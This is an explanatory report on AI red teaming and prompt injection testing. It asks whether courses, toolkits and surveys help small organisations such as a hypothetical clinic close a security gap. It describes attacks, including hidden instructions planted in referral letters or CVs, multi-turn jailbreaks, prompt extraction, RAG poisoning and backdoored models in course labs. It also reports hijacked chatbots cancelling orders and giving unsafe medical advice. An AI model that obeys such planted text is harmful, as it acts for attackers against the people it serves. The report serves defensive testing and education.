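# Training, open-source toolkits and shared knowledge bases for AI security testing, and whether they narrow the gap in resilience

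## AI security testing and the case for spreading it

AI security testing means attacking an AI system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. When testers play the attacker, the work is called red teaming, which *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) defines broadly as probing a system methodically, as an adversary would. The practice began in military war games and spread to cybersecurity and then to AI. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

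AI developers and large firms hold most of the skill in AI security testing. OpenAI has trained a model called GPT-Red solely to attack other models. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that the training used as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training jobs, and that OpenAI keeps the model in-house. A clinic, a charity or a town council has nothing comparable, though it may well run a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. The resilience gap is the difference between well-resourced and poorly resourced organisations in their ability to withstand and recover from attacks. People have tried to measure parts of it with surveys, and several kinds of free or cheap help are meant to narrow it.

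### A clinic tests its chatbot

Suppose a small clinic has a chatbot that books, moves and cancels appointments. It consists of a large language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next), a page of instructions from the clinic, and a connection to the booking calendar. Patients write to it in ordinary sentences, and it also reads the referral letters they attach.

The clinic first decides what to protect. Nobody should be able to see or cancel another patient's appointment, and the chatbot should not give advice about medicines. The tester then writes a threat model, which records for each requirement who might attack, what they can reach and what harm would follow. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats the threat model as central to any exercise because it defines which attacks are in scope and what counts as a failure.

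A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a patient might present a request for a dangerous dose as a scene in a novel. Prompt injection is an attack that places text in the system's input to make it follow the attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. The attacker doesn't have to be the person chatting, since a referral letter could carry a line in white type telling the chatbot to clear Friday's bookings. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a similar example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application.

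Both dangers are plausible. When OpenAI aimed GPT-Red at an AI-run vending machine in its own office, the attacks cancelled another customer's order. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) reports that a Korean team ran 216 conversations between virtual patients and three chatbot models, and that text the team injected produced unsafe recommendations in 94.4% of them. Those models were small and cheap and are now well out of date, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones. A low-cost booking service might still be using something similar.

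Next the tester judges each result by reading the reply and comparing the calendar before and after, since a chatbot can answer politely while it deletes a booking. If 3 attempts out of 20 worked, the attack success rate is 15%. That rate depends on the judging rule as much as on the attacks. A tester who counts every mention of another patient's name will get a higher rate than one who counts only disclosed appointment times.

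To fix what it found, the clinic could filter out letters containing suspicious phrases, but David C warns against relying on this because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. NVIDIA's in-house testers report in *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* that attackers routinely get round rules written into the prompt, and they recommend limits enforced by software outside the model. The clinic's booking system would then let each chat access only the appointments of the patient who has logged in. The white type might still fool the model, but the model could no longer cancel other patients' visits.

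Finally, the tester runs the old attacks again, along with some new ones and a batch of ordinary bookings. The bookings are included because a defence that stops attacks may also stop the system from doing its normal work. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a trial in which a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than a rival defence, but the AI agent it protected (a model that acts through other software) finished the user's real task only 16.19% of the time.

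### What sets it apart from penetration testing

Security firms have long done penetration testing, which means breaking into ordinary software and networks with the owner's permission. If the clinic hired one, the tester might find a web form that passes typed commands straight to the database. A programmer would change a few lines, and the attack would then fail every time the tester repeated it. Finding a flaw, fixing it and confirming the fix are all less certain with the chatbot.

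A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and comply with the same request later. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small models, each under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how much chance enters). The AI judge's verdict varied between combinations for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Some of that variation came from inconsistency in the judge, and much of it from the higher temperatures. For one model, a single try matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at the highest setting.

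Attackers can keep retrying, so a small tester who makes only a few attempts can miss an attack that works. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) repeated five injection tasks 25 times each in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, and the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80%. If an attack works one time in 20 and each try is independent, a tester who tries it 20 times has about a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of seeing no success, while an attacker who tries it 100 times would almost certainly get through.

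Attacks are also written in natural language, so a receptionist can attempt a jailbreak without knowing any code. This also makes the attacks impossible to list in full, and they can build up over a whole conversation. Cisco compared single messages with longer exchanges on 15 commercial models (Help Net Security, *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, 2026). The attack success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% on single messages to 73% in conversation. The rate for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell from a relatively high level on single messages to about 8% in conversation, the lowest of all the models. A clinic that compared suppliers on single messages alone could easily pick the weaker one.

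Fixes may also not last. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, the web-form attack described above. SQL injection can be fully prevented because databases can keep commands and data apart. A language model processes both as a single stream of text, and developers can only try to add a separation on top. David C therefore doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equally complete fix. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary security has a few similar cases, including Spectre, a class of processor flaws that the industry manages by patching known exploits and adding other layers of protection. CAISI's work shows how quickly a good test result can become outdated. The best published attack succeeded 11% of the time against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers then wrote new attacks for that model, and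 the success rate rose to 81%.

Models have become much harder to hijack since then. Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on its Opus 5 model across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, though that result applies to Anthropic's own software. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) sensibly concludes that prevention remains impossible in general, while blocking in specific cases keeps improving. Progress is very uneven. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* cites figures from the testing company Gray Swan, in which attackers with 15 attempts hijacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The choice of model may therefore affect the clinic's exposure more than any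 test it could run, and a supplier often makes that choice.

### Six links from access to a narrower gap

Four kinds of resource are meant to make this testing feasible for organisations like the clinic. Courses teach people how the attacks work and how to plan a test. Toolkits are programs that send ready-made attacks to an AI system and score the replies. Knowledge bases are shared catalogues of attacks, vulnerabilities or past incidents that help testers decide what to try. Public exercises invite outsiders to attack a system under agreed rules. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws on one in which more than 400 people attacked 13 models and succeeded at least once against each.

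The case for spreading these instruments assumes a chain of events, and different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of it.

| Link | What it means at the clinic | Evidence that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The practice manager can find, afford and open a course or toolkit | Surveys, course documents, audits of knowledge bases |
| Skill | The manager can plan an attack and judge the reply | Classroom studies |
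| Tests run | The manager attacks the clinic's own chatbot | Follow-up in the field |
| Flaws found | The attacks expose a real weakness | Laboratory tests of toolkits and records of public exercises, usually on other systems; follow-up in the field |
| Flaws fixed | The attack and its variants fail on a retest | Follow-up that includes the retest |
| Gap narrowed | The clinic gains ground on better-resourced organisations | Repeated surveys or incident records that compare the two groups |

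Training and free toolkits can fail to improve security at any step. A manager may download a toolkit but never learn to read its output. Another may pass a course but lack the time or permission to run tests. Sinha and colleagues note that the usage policies of leading model providers often give no protection to good-faith security research. A third may run many tests but miss important parts of the system. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, describes red teaming as real-world attacks on the complete system, whereas a novice with a toolkit may test only the model and not its connection to a calendar.

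Finding more flaws may not produce a better defence. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology tested two automated attack tools on the same small model across 560 practice tasks, Help Net Security reports. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model separately on each set of attacks and tested both versions against methods they had not been trained on. At its worst, the version trained on PISmith's attacks failed on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other. The test was small and used tasks chosen for their known weaknesses, but the pattern appeared in three of its four set-ups. The researchers attribute it at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds an attack that works, it keeps rewording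 it, so thousands of examples train the model to resist only a few techniques.

The last link is harder still to establish, because the gap depends on how fast both sides improve. OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models, and Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection a sixth as often as its best model from four months earlier. If the clinic improves more slowly than that, the gap widens even though the clinic is safer. The gap can also narrow when a clinic's supplier moves to a hardened model. This protects the clinic even if nobody there has taken a course, so a later survey could wrongly credit the training.

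### Lower barriers and false assurance

Sinha and colleagues base their case for open tools on the history of ordinary security, where testers have long had free, well-maintained collections such as Kali Linux and Metasploit. These automate common tasks and let people combine many tools. Criminals can use them too, but Sinha and colleagues argue that defenders gain more, because finding weaknesses quickly and repeatably lets them patch a system before it goes live. The tools also help defenders remove the easy flaws that attackers tend to try first. AI testing had little comparable in 2025. Most of its tools were research code that few people maintained, and they tested the model but not the software around it. Sinha and colleagues recommend that testers publish and maintain what they build, connect it to existing security tools so that teams with less AI expertise can use it, and build in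 logging, reproducibility and safety controls.

This position paper relies on an analogy, but a trial of novices with and without good tools would be better evidence. The analogy is also weaker for AI, because defenders in ordinary security get their advantage from patching, and the paper itself argues that many AI flaws have no patch. The clinic can still respond by limiting what the chatbot can do, but it has to make that design decision itself, even with a list of successful attacks. The paper is also written for existing red teams. Its argument is most convincing for a hospital group or a mid-sized firm with security staff but no AI specialist, and less so for a clinic with neither.

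However, easy testing may make people feel safer than they are. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) grant that red teaming has value, but they call it close to "security theater" when companies and officials present it as a cure for every risk. Both also worked on *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, so wanting better tools is compatible with distrusting the claims people base on them. CSET gives the example of a bank that mainly fears a smooth talker who persuades an employee to open the vault. The bank learns little from giving its testers lockpicks and finding the vault still shut. Similarly, a clinic could scan its chatbot for jailbreaks, find that none succeed, and still know nothing about its referral letters. CSET adds that teams with little coding skill have to rely on ready-made interfaces, which may fit their threat model less closely. If so, easy tools are most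 likely to mislead the people they are supposed to help.

It is unclear how often owners drop other precautions after a clean report. CSET reviewed 23 tools and related resources, and Feffer and Sinha surveyed industry cases and research papers, but neither method can measure this. Careful reporting would still reduce the risk. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, searched four leading models for jailbreaks that work across a whole category of dangerous requests, and published the results in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It found one on Grok 4.5 for about $58 and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported that finding one on either of those two would cost more than $14,200, the level its search had reached, and warned that meeting its minimum standard does not make a model secure. The clinic could report its own clean result in the same way,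 with the attacks it tried, the number of attempts and the date.

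## Surveys of who lacks security skills

Judging whether courses and toolkits narrow the resilience gap requires measuring the gap first. One international attempt is the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026). The Forum, which brings companies and governments together, prepared it with the consultancy Accenture and ran the survey from 25 August to 1 October 2025. It received 873 responses and, after checking who the respondents were, kept 804 from 92 countries. The respondents included 316 chief information security officers (the executives who run an organisation's security), 105 chief executives and 123 other senior executives, as well as academics, civil society and public-sector security leaders.

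The World Economic Forum does not mention random selection in its account of the survey's method. It thanks security bodies such as ISC2 and the Cloud Security Alliance for contributing, so the sample probably leans towards people already in touch with the profession. The survey's size categories are also very broad, with small organisations having annual revenue below $250 million and large ones above $5.5 billion. A village clinic and a hospital group with revenue of $200 million would both count as small, but only the hospital group is likely to employ anyone who would answer such a survey.

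### Weak resilience and missing skills

The World Economic Forum defines cyber resilience as an organisation's ability to limit the effect of serious incidents on its main goals. In its survey, 17% of respondents rated their own organisation's resilience as insufficient, 64% said it met minimum requirements and 19% said it exceeded them. The share answering "insufficient" was 37% among non-governmental organisations (NGOs), 23% among public bodies and 11% among private firms. Small organisations gave that answer twice as often as large ones. Public bodies were also slightly more likely than private firms to say they exceeded their requirements (24% against 22%), so the public sector seems more divided than uniformly weak.

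One of the survey's two questions about skills let respondents pick up to three challenges that most held back their resilience. A shortage of cybersecurity skills was picked by 46% of small organisations and 29% of large ones. By sector, 57% of public bodies, 51% of NGOs and 38% of private firms picked it. NGOs picked lack of funds even more often, at 62%. Free software saves them a licence fee, but someone still has to pay for the hours spent using it.

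The other question was whether the workforce had the skills to meet its current security objectives. Among organisations with insufficient resilience, 85% said they were missing critical people and skills, compared with 22% of highly resilient organisations. The regional answers to this question and the one on resilience are below.

| Region | Insufficient resilience | Missing critical people and skills |
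|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 32% | 63% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25% | 65% |
| East Asia and Pacific | 16% | 44% |
| South Asia | 15% | 43% |
| North America | 14% | 48% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 13% | 47% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 13% | 43% |

Respondents in Sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America stand out in their answers on both missing skills and resilience. Elsewhere, the two answers are only weakly related. For example, North American respondents reported missing skills more often than South Asian respondents but rated their resilience about the same.

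### Checks on AI tools

One question that comes close to AI security testing asked whether the organisation had a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them. The World Economic Forum reports that 64% had one, up from 37% a year earlier. That 64% includes 40% who review their tools periodically and 24% who review them once. Another 29% had no process and 7% didn't know. New attacks can quickly make a single review out of date, as they did in CAISI's tests.

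The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) broke the earlier figure down by organisation size. 31% of small organisations had a process, compared with 46% of medium ones and 59% of large ones. The 2026 edition divides the answers by resilience instead, with 71% of highly resilient organisations reviewing AI tools periodically, compared with 20% of insufficiently resilient ones. The published figures therefore don't show whether small organisations caught up or fell further behind over the year.

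The overall rise of 27 percentage points is too big to dismiss as chance. The 2025 edition had only 321 qualified respondents, according to the World Economic Forum, but if both samples had been random, their margins of error would have been about 5 and 3 points. A change in the mix of organisation sizes can't explain the whole rise either, because even a sample made up entirely of large organisations would have reached only 59% at the previous year's rates. The two samples could still differ in other ways, such as how closely the respondents follow AI.

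Even if the rise is real, it can't be credited to any course, toolkit, knowledge base or public exercise, because the Forum doesn't connect the answers to the use of any of them. In the same survey, 87% of respondents thought AI vulnerabilities had increased over the year, and 58% said that regulation helped them raise security with their boards. Either could have prompted new checks. The word "process" is also broad. A large bank might attack every chatbot before launch, while the clinic might ask its supplier to fill in a form, and both could truthfully answer yes.

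An official British survey had much less encouraging results. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* says the survey used random probability sampling, intended to represent businesses of all sizes and charities in all income bands. It criticises other surveys for leaving out organisations with fewer than 50 employees, which are the overwhelming majority of businesses and charities and typically employ no security or IT specialist. The results summary, *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, reports that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and that 24% of those, or about 7% of all businesses, had security measures for its risks. *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack confirms UK survey*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, gives a figure of around 25% for businesses and charities together, similar to the 24% for businesses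 alone.

The British 24% and the Forum's 64% aren't directly comparable, because the British figure covers security measures of any kind and includes businesses that were only considering AI and had little reason to protect it yet. The British sample is still a far better guide to organisations like the clinic. Neither figure measures skill. The closest measure is from the Forum's survey, where 54% cited insufficient knowledge or skills as an obstacle to using AI for cybersecurity. But that question concerns AI as a defensive tool, and someone who can run an AI-based email filter may not know how to test a chatbot for prompt injection.

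### Self-ratings and the direction of cause

Each respondent judges resilience against their own organisation's requirements. A bank that expects to restore payments within an hour may rate its resilience insufficient, while a clinic that would accept a week on paper calendars may say it meets the minimum. Ratings can also get worse as people learn more about the threats. According to the World Economic Forum, 5% of small organisations and 13% of large ones called their resilience insufficient in 2022. By 2025, 35% of small organisations and 7% of large ones did. Small organisations may have become weaker or more aware of their weakness, and a change in who responded could also have contributed.

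Answers may also depend on who responds. The World Economic Forum reports that 35% of chief executives in North America said their organisation was missing critical skills, compared with 48% of all respondents there. In Europe and Central Asia the figures were 33% and 43%. These comparisons are rough, since the survey had only 105 chief executives across seven regions, but an executive may well miss a shortage that the security team deals with every day.

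Skills probably improve resilience, since trained staff can find weaknesses and restore systems faster, but the contrast between 85% and 22% doesn't prove it. A resilient organisation may also find it easier to recruit, and money could explain both its skills and its resilience. Among chief executives of insufficiently resilient organisations, 63% named lack of funds as a challenge and 56% named skills. These percentages are weak evidence, because every figure published for this group is consistent with a total of just 16 people.

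The link between the two answers is also partly circular, because the same person gave both, and someone who has just said that the organisation lacks the staff to meet its security objectives is unlikely to call its resilience excellent. These findings also concern cybersecurity in general, including backups, passwords and fraud, and an organisation could do well on all of these without ever having tested its chatbot.

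### Measuring the gap

Measuring the resilience gap requires choosing which organisations to compare, what to count, and how to express the distance between them. Revenue is a convenient stand-in for resources, though an NGO and a software start-up with the same revenue may differ greatly in what they can spend on security. The choice of what to count matters even more. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 69% of large businesses and 65% of medium ones reported a breach, compared with 46% of small and 42% of micro businesses. Larger businesses may attract more attacks and notice more of them, so the lower rates among smaller businesses don't necessarily mean they are more secure. The survey includes only breaches that organisations could identify and were willing to report.

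Whether the gap narrows can also depend on how it is calculated. If the share of small organisations lacking skills fell from 46% to 36%, and the share of large ones fell from 29% to 20%, the difference would shrink from 17 to 16 percentage points, but the ratio between the shares would rise from about 1.6 to 1.8.

| | Small | Large | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 46% | 29% | 17 points | 1.59 |
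| After | 36% | 20% | 16 points | 1.80 |

The difference between small and large organisations has shrunk by a point, because small ones improved by 10 points and large ones by 9. The ratio has grown, because large organisations started from a lower figure and reduced it by a larger proportion (31%, against 22%). Promoters and critics of a training scheme could therefore use the same table to report opposite changes in the gap, depending on which measure they chose.

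The ratio also depends on whether one counts the organisations that lack the skills or those that have them. Counting those that have them would give a rise from 54% to 64% for small organisations and from 71% to 80% for large ones. Large organisations would then be 1.31 times as likely to have the skills before and 1.25 times as likely afterwards, so this ratio narrows. The difference in percentage points is the same either way, which is a good reason to report it first, with the underlying percentages beside it.

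A one-point change would mean very little. With 200 randomly chosen organisations in each group each year, sampling error alone could move the difference by about 13 points in either direction. Changes to the questionnaire can also affect it. The Forum has figures for legacy systems (old equipment and software that is hard to secure) as a challenge in 2026, but not in 2025. If that option was new, some respondents may have chosen it instead of skills, since they could pick only three.

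The World Economic Forum's results show why the measure should be chosen before drawing a conclusion. In the executive summary of the 2026 edition, the Forum states that unequal access to resources and expertise continues to widen cyber inequity. Yet small organisations reported insufficient resilience five times as often as large ones in the 2025 edition and only twice as often in the 2026 edition. The difference between their rates probably also shrank from the 28 percentage points reported in 2025. If the rate for small organisations is now twice that for large ones, the difference equals the large organisations' rate, which is unlikely to be above the overall average of 17%. The gap narrowed on this measure, but the two samples of volunteers are not alike, so they are weak evidence for a trend in either direction.

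### Crediting a programme

Even a reliably measured narrowing of the gap would not show what caused it. To attribute the change to a programme, an evaluator has to estimate how the same organisations would have fared without it, and a comparison group provides that estimate.

Suppose 200 small clinics apply for a free course in testing chatbots, and the organisers draw lots for 100 places. At the start, 46% of each group lack the skills. A year later, 36% of the clinics that took the course still lack them, compared with 40% of those that didn't. A survey of the first group alone would show an improvement of 10 points. But the second group improved by 6 points without the course, perhaps because of a new regulation or better guidance from suppliers. The best estimate of the course's effect is therefore 4 points. Drawing lots matters because clinics that volunteer for training may be the ones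 that would have improved anyway.

This trial would still be too small, because with 100 clinics in each group, the margin of error on the 4-point difference is about 13 points. A trial would need roughly 2,300 clinics in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 4 points. Smaller trials can work if the course has a much larger effect or if the evaluator uses a more sensitive measure than a yes-or-no answer.

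When a lottery is impossible, the evaluator can find similar clinics outside the programme and compare how much each group changed. This assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the course, which is easier to believe if they had been changing at similar rates for several years beforehand. Large organisations are needed to measure the gap, but they are a poor comparison group here because they have their own budgets and staff, so their progress is weak evidence of what an untrained clinic would have done.

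The comparison clinics may also be getting help elsewhere. The World Economic Forum reports that in a poll at one of its meetings in October 2025, 34% of the experts said their organisations gave formal support to smaller or less-resourced ones, and another 31% said theirs gave informal help. If so, a trial would measure what the course adds to such help, and could find little effect even if the course taught its material well. The Forum also credits volunteer schemes such as CyberPeace Builders with improving resilience, but gives no comparison group for them.

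A successful course can still barely narrow the wider gap. If a country has 10,000 small clinics and 100 of them gain 4 points, the national average rises by 0.04 points, which no survey would detect. Evaluators therefore have to follow the clinics that took part. They also need a better measure than self-ratings, because a manager who had never heard of prompt injection might report no skills shortage before the course and a serious one after it. Asking the manager to find a planted flaw in a practice chatbot before and after the course would avoid that problem.

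## Training courses and what they ask of learners

A course can improve skills only if the people who need it can afford it, follow it and find time for it. Providers publish their prices, prerequisites and equipment lists, so course documents are good evidence of whether people can take a course, but not of how much they learn.

### Seven courses compared

*AI-300*, from the security training company OffSec, is among the most demanding courses in attacking AI systems. It is for experienced professionals, who work through 50 to 100 hours of material and then sit a 24-hour exam in which they break into a simulated company's AI systems. Members of Microsoft's AI red team have taught at Black Hat, a security conference, and two of them lead a self-paced course, Informa Connect's *Offensive Security for GenAI Models and Agent Systems*. In Britain, QA runs a two-day class. *SpecterOps & OpenAI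 launch AI security training course* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes an eight-hour course that the security firm SpecterOps built with OpenAI's models.

Hack The Box developed its 12-module *AI Red Teamer* course with Google and offers it on a subscription platform. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming 101* is a free series of ten videos, and its *AI Red Teaming Playground Labs* adds 12 free practice challenges. *AI Red Team Academy* is a free, open-source course with eight labs.

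The table uses standard prices from OffSec's *Pricing* and the rates in Hack The Box's *Pricing changes on HTB Academy*, which took effect on 12 October 2026.

| Course | Price | Hours | Prerequisites | Language | Practice target | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSec AI-300 | $1,749 (November 2026) | 50–100, plus exam | Solid security fundamentals, basic familiarity with AI | English | Yes | 24-hour practical exam |
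| Informa Connect (Black Hat) | $799 (undated) | Not stated | Intermediate Python, basic machine learning | English | Hands-on exercises | None listed |
| QA | From £3,495 + VAT (undated) | 2 days | Security principles, basic scripting | English | Yes | Scored challenges, no exam |
| SpecterOps and OpenAI | Not stated (October 2026) | 8 | None listed; for security practitioners | English | Hands-on labs | None listed |
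| Hack The Box | $550 a year with exam (October 2026) | Not stated; 230 sections | None listed; rated "hard" | English, with AI translation | Yes | 7-day practical exam with report |
| Microsoft videos and labs | Free, plus model usage (July 2025) | Not stated | For the labs: Docker, Python, Azure OpenAI key | English | Yes | Learners judge themselves |
| *AI Red Team Academy* | Free (undated) | 60–80 | Python, command line, Docker, basic machine learning | English | Yes | None listed |

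The SpecterOps course might be free, so its missing price matters. *Introducing the SpecterOps Tradecraft Academy* (Chiles, 2026) announced the platform that hosts it, where the first three courses were free. This one may not be, and it also includes 30 days of access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Lack of experience is often a bigger barrier than price. A student can use Hack The Box for $10 a month, with access to the same tiers of material as the $550 plan but without the exam. But almost every provider writes for people who already work in security or software. Informa Connect rates its course as suitable for beginners but requires intermediate Python. Antisyphon Training's *Attacking and Defending AI* assumes no knowledge of the AI technologies involved, but is intended for security professionals. Courses for "beginners" are usually for security professionals who are new to AI. The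 manager of a small clinic could watch Microsoft's videos, which are aimed partly at business leaders, but would probably get stuck at the labs, which run on Docker, software that packages a program with everything it needs.

Equipment can also exclude people. *SEC536*, a three-day course by Nethercott and Douglas from the training company SANS, requires an Intel laptop with 100 GB of free space. Nethercott and Douglas warn that Macs with Apple's own processors cannot run the labs and that some downloads reach 40 to 50 GB. These requirements could rule out the course for a charity with old laptops and a metered connection, even if someone else paid the fee. Antisyphon Training requires accounts with three providers of AI models for another of its classes, so learners may have to pay for usage on top of the fee.

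Of the seven providers in the table, only Informa Connect states the language of instruction, so the other entries give the language of the course page. Hack The Box's automatic translation may help, but learners also need practice testing in the languages their own users speak. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* notes that most AI testing remains limited to English. In the World Economic Forum's survey, Latin America and Sub-Saharan Africa had the largest reported skills shortages, and courses taught only in English will be inaccessible to many people in both regions.

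Time limits put further pressure on people who study around a full-time job. OffSec's $1,749 bundle includes 90 days of lab access and one exam attempt. Fitting 50 to 100 hours of study into that time takes about four to eight hours a week, not counting revision. A plan with a year's access and two attempts has a standard price of $2,749.

In *Who Teaches AI Red-Teaming Hands-On?*, Givre argues that people who teach themselves lack feedback on their work and a vulnerable system they are allowed to attack. Givre sells a competing course, and the free labs from Microsoft and *AI Red Team Academy* do provide systems to attack, but the point about feedback is stronger. When Microsoft's staff taught their challenges at Black Hat, reviewers read, scored and commented on learners' conversations with the chatbot. The free version has no such review, and Microsoft tells learners to decide for themselves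 whether they have completed a challenge. Beginners probably need feedback most on this decision, because judging whether an attack worked is one of the harder parts of testing.

### A free syllabus, lab by lab

*AI Red Team Academy* publishes the tasks in all eight labs, so readers can see what learners practise. But the course has no exam to test whether learners can do these tasks afterwards.

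In the first lab, the learner installs a small language model on their own computer, along with a vulnerable chatbot and the toolkits garak, PyRIT and promptfoo. They then scan the chatbot with garak and sort the findings using MITRE ATLAS, a shared catalogue of attacks on AI. Afterwards, they can set up a safe place to practise and run a basic scan.

In the second lab, learners practise manually attacking a series of chatbots with progressively stronger defences. They extract hidden instructions, disguise forbidden requests by encoding them, and build up attacks over several messages. They then compare the methods by calculating the attack success rate of each.

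The third lab covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. The learner builds a RAG system, plants a malicious document in its collection and tries to recover private text from its database. They can then check whether a document can change a chatbot's behaviour, which is the danger the clinic's referral letters pose.

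In the fourth lab, several AI agents share the work of a customer-service desk. The learner maps which agents trust each other, takes over one to influence the others, and misuses the agents' access to other software. The learner also builds and tests defences. At the clinic, someone with these skills could check whether an attacker can use the chatbot to cancel other patients' bookings.

The fifth lab covers models and software that an organisation downloads from others. The learner creates a model with a hidden trigger, poisons some training data and builds a model file that runs hostile code when someone opens it. The lab ends with defensive checks, after which the learner can inspect a downloaded model for signs of tampering. In the sixth lab, the learner copies a model's behaviour by sending it many queries and tries to recover its training data. They can then estimate how much an outsider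 could extract and test whether limiting queries helps. Both labs matter most to organisations that train or host their own models, so the clinic could reasonably skip them.

In the seventh lab, learners automate the work. They run the three toolkits against several models, write new probes (packaged attacks) and set up tests that run whenever the software changes. This teaches them to retest after each update, because an old weakness may return. In the final lab, they investigate a realistic business application, combine several weaknesses into one attack and write a report with severity scores and a plan for fixing the problems. This gives them practice in running a whole test and explaining the results to a manager.

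The course offers a lot of free material, but a beginner could fail before the first lab. The download command on the course's front page has a file name but no web address, so it fails as printed. An experienced programmer would see the problem at once and use the download buttons instead.

### Single models and whole systems

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that the field concentrates on flaws in individual models and neglects the systems around them. The paper separates micro-level testing of the model from macro-level testing across seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement. It adds a meta level for problems that appear only when agents, people and organisations interact. At the clinic, a micro-level test might check whether the model refuses to recommend a dangerous dose. A macro-level test would also examine who can change the booking calendar, what happens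 to stored referral letters and whether the clinic needs a chatbot.

Microsoft's free labs largely fit the criticism. In nine of the 12 challenges, the learner tries to talk a chatbot into revealing a secret or producing forbidden content. In the other three, the learner uses a doctored web page to influence the model. The exercises are useful, but none involves an agent with access to a tool such as a calendar. Microsoft's live class was broader. According to Black Hat's *AI Red Teaming in Practice*, it also covered traditional software flaws and used real vulnerabilities from Microsoft's products to show how the company finds and fixes them.

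OffSec's (2026) syllabus addresses the technical part of the criticism most fully. Its 11 modules include agents, groups of agents, RAG, the software supply chain, cloud infrastructure and threat modelling, and they end with an attack on a complete business environment. One module covers the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. Nethercott and Douglas also go well beyond the model, with labs on agents, programming interfaces and web flaws that attackers can reach through a chat window. *AI Red Team Academy* teaches much of the same material for free.

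Hack The Box's 12 modules cover many topics, but with a different emphasis. Of the 230 sections, 63 teach ways to fool classifiers, which are models that sort items into categories such as spam and legitimate email. Another 49 cover AI theory and model building. Only 40 deal mainly with prompt injection, unsafe handling of a model's output or weaknesses in the surrounding application. This mix may suit a specialist who will test many kinds of AI. If a clinic wanted to test one chatbot, its staff would spend most of their study time on other topics.

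The SpecterOps course also covers agents and infrastructure, along with the use of AI in defensive work, in eight hours. QA's course includes labs on agents and a session on setting up a red-team programme. Neither outline shows how much practice learners get on each topic, and a course can list every part of a system but cover most of them in little depth.

Even the broadest technical courses answer only part of the criticism. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends that testing start before a system is built and involve legal, policy and subject experts. OffSec, SANS and *AI Red Team Academy* all teach people to attack existing systems, and none has a module on whether to use AI at all. The clinic's receptionist and doctors could help with that question without installing Docker, because they know which mistakes would hurt patients. A half-day workshop for them might be more useful than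 another technical certificate, though the paper doesn't test its approach against a narrower one. It also acknowledges that methods from ordinary security may not transfer to AI and that its broader approach would be hard to coordinate.

### The cost of training five people

Suppose a regional health charity wants to train five employees, and each hour of an employee's time costs it $50. It could pay for OffSec's AI-300, with each employee spending 75 hours on study (the middle of OffSec's range) and 24 hours on the exam, all in working time. It could instead pay for a two-day conference class such as DEF CON's *AI SecureOps*, which cost $2,000 in August 2026 and ran from 8 am to 5 pm on both days, a total of 18 hours.

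The free route combines the 70-hour midpoint for *AI Red Team Academy* with an assumed 10 hours on Microsoft's labs. *AI Red Team Academy* runs its models locally, so it has no usage charge, but Microsoft's labs require a paid connection to a model. If each person sends 100 messages in each of the 12 challenges, at 5,000 tokens (the pieces of text that providers bill for) per message, the team uses 30 million tokens, which cost $150 at an assumed $5 per million. The table assumes that the two paid courses include model usage.

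| | OffSec AI-300 | DEF CON class | Free route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees for five | $8,745 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Staff hours for five | 495 | 90 | 400 |
| Staff time at $50 an hour | $24,750 | $4,500 | $20,000 |
| Model usage | Included | Included | $150 |
| **Total** | **$33,495** | **$14,500** | **$20,150** |

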